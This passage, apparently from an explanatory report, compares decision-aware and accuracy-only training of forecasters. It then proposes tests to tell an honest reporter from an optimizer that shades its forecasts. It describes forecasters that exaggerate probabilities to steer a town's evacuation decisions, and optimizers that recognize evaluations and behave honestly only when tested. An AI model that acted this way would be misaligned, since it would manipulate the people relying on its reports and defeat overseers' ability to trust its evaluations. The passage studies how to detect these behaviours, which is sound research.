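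A more flexible model can remove much of the extra cost of accuracy-only training. The model that could only multiply the river's level by one number cost the town 22.5 a day when trained on squared error. If the developer also lets it add a constant, training on squared error gives forecasts of 0.25 on low mornings and 0.40 on high ones. Both forecasts are accurate, and the town's cost falls to 20 a day, the same as with decision-aware training.

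Hu and colleagues found the same pattern on a grid of roads. With an overly simple linear model, SPO+ beat accuracy-first training, though its decisions could still be poor. With a flexible model, accuracy-first training beat SPO+ and did only slightly worse than it did with a perfectly specified model. But a flexible model doesn't always make accuracy-only training competitive. When Mandi and colleagues had a neural network predict the cost of crossing each square of a video-game map from a picture, accuracy-only training did clearly worse than the decision-aware methods.

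Some developers want a simple model because people can follow how it works. But simple models tend to be misspecified, and decision-aware training helps misspecified models most, so the developer may have to choose between a model people can follow and a forecast they can read as a probability. Hu and colleagues ask why anyone with a misspecified model would keep the forecasting step when they could train a policy directly. Training a policy directly is also safer in one way, because nobody would mistake its output for a probability.

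### Telling a reporter from an optimizer

Three tests could show whether a forecaster's numbers depend on what they will bring about.

To test a frozen forecaster for agency, the tester changes only the stated utility in the input (the town's threshold or evacuation cost) and checks whether the flood probability moves. A language model's answers vary even when the input stays the same, so the tester has to ask many times. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 0.05, asking 100 times with each version would make a shift of 0.03 easy to see.

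A shift can have an innocent explanation. For example, the model might have learned that towns with high thresholds rarely flood. If so, or if the model is repeating a habit, the shift should remain when the input states that nobody will act on the forecast.

The event also has to be one that the user can't influence. If the town has a sluice gate that becomes too expensive to open, the gate stays shut and the correct flood probability rises from 0.25 to 0.80. The tester should then ask for one forecast conditional on the gate being open and another conditional on it being shut, and neither should change with the cost of opening the gate.

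This test needs a language model with decision-aware training. The forecasters in the benchmarks take inputs like weather readings and map images, which contain no costs to edit. OpenForecaster, FutureWorld and AlphaBet could accept an edited cost as input, but their developers trained them on accuracy. The nearest result comes from Williams and colleagues' chatbots, which changed their answers depending on who was asking.

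A developer can check for exaggerated forecasts by training two models with the same design and records, one on accuracy and one on decision outcomes, and comparing their forecasts on new days. Comparing two accuracy-trained models with different random starting points shows how much difference to expect by chance. In the hesitant town, which evacuates only when the forecast reaches 0.4, exaggeration should appear mostly on days when the true probability is between 0.2 and 0.4.

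Researchers have run half of this test many times. Hu, Mandi, Jeon and their colleagues all trained comparable models on different losses, but they scored them mainly on regret, which measures how good the decisions were, not how the forecasts differed. The test also can't detect anything that both models learned from the same records, such as the press office's exaggeration.

Checking calibration when the forecast can't change the action can show whether a forecaster exaggerates to influence people. Suppose the town must evacuate on certain days whatever the forecast, because engineers are repairing a dam. A forecaster that exaggerates to make people leave has no reason to do so on those days, provided its input mentions the repairs. If its forecasts are calibrated on those days and too high on the others, it exaggerates only when that can affect the decision. If they are too high on both,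 training has left it with a fixed distortion.

This takes many days of data. With 100 days, a reported probability of 0.40 differs from a true 0.30 by only about two standard errors. In a related check, Hudson's simulation measured accuracy on all actions as well as on the ones the user took, and the two diverged under an ordinary log score.

The table gives the results to expect from four kinds of forecaster.

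| Forecaster | Editing the stated cost | Comparison with a twin | Calibration when nobody can act on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | No change | Same, apart from chance | Good |
| Fixed distortion left by training | No change | Different | Poor |
| Optimizer that responds to the situation | Forecasts move | Different | Possibly good |
| Optimizer that recognizes tests | No change | Possibly the same | Good |

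An optimizer that recognizes tests could get the same test results as an honest reporter. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some current systems can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. A tester can make detection harder by presenting old records in the same format as live requests, but can't rule it out. A lookup table with ten stored numbers can't recognize a test, so good results are much stronger evidence of honest reporting for the table than for a language model.
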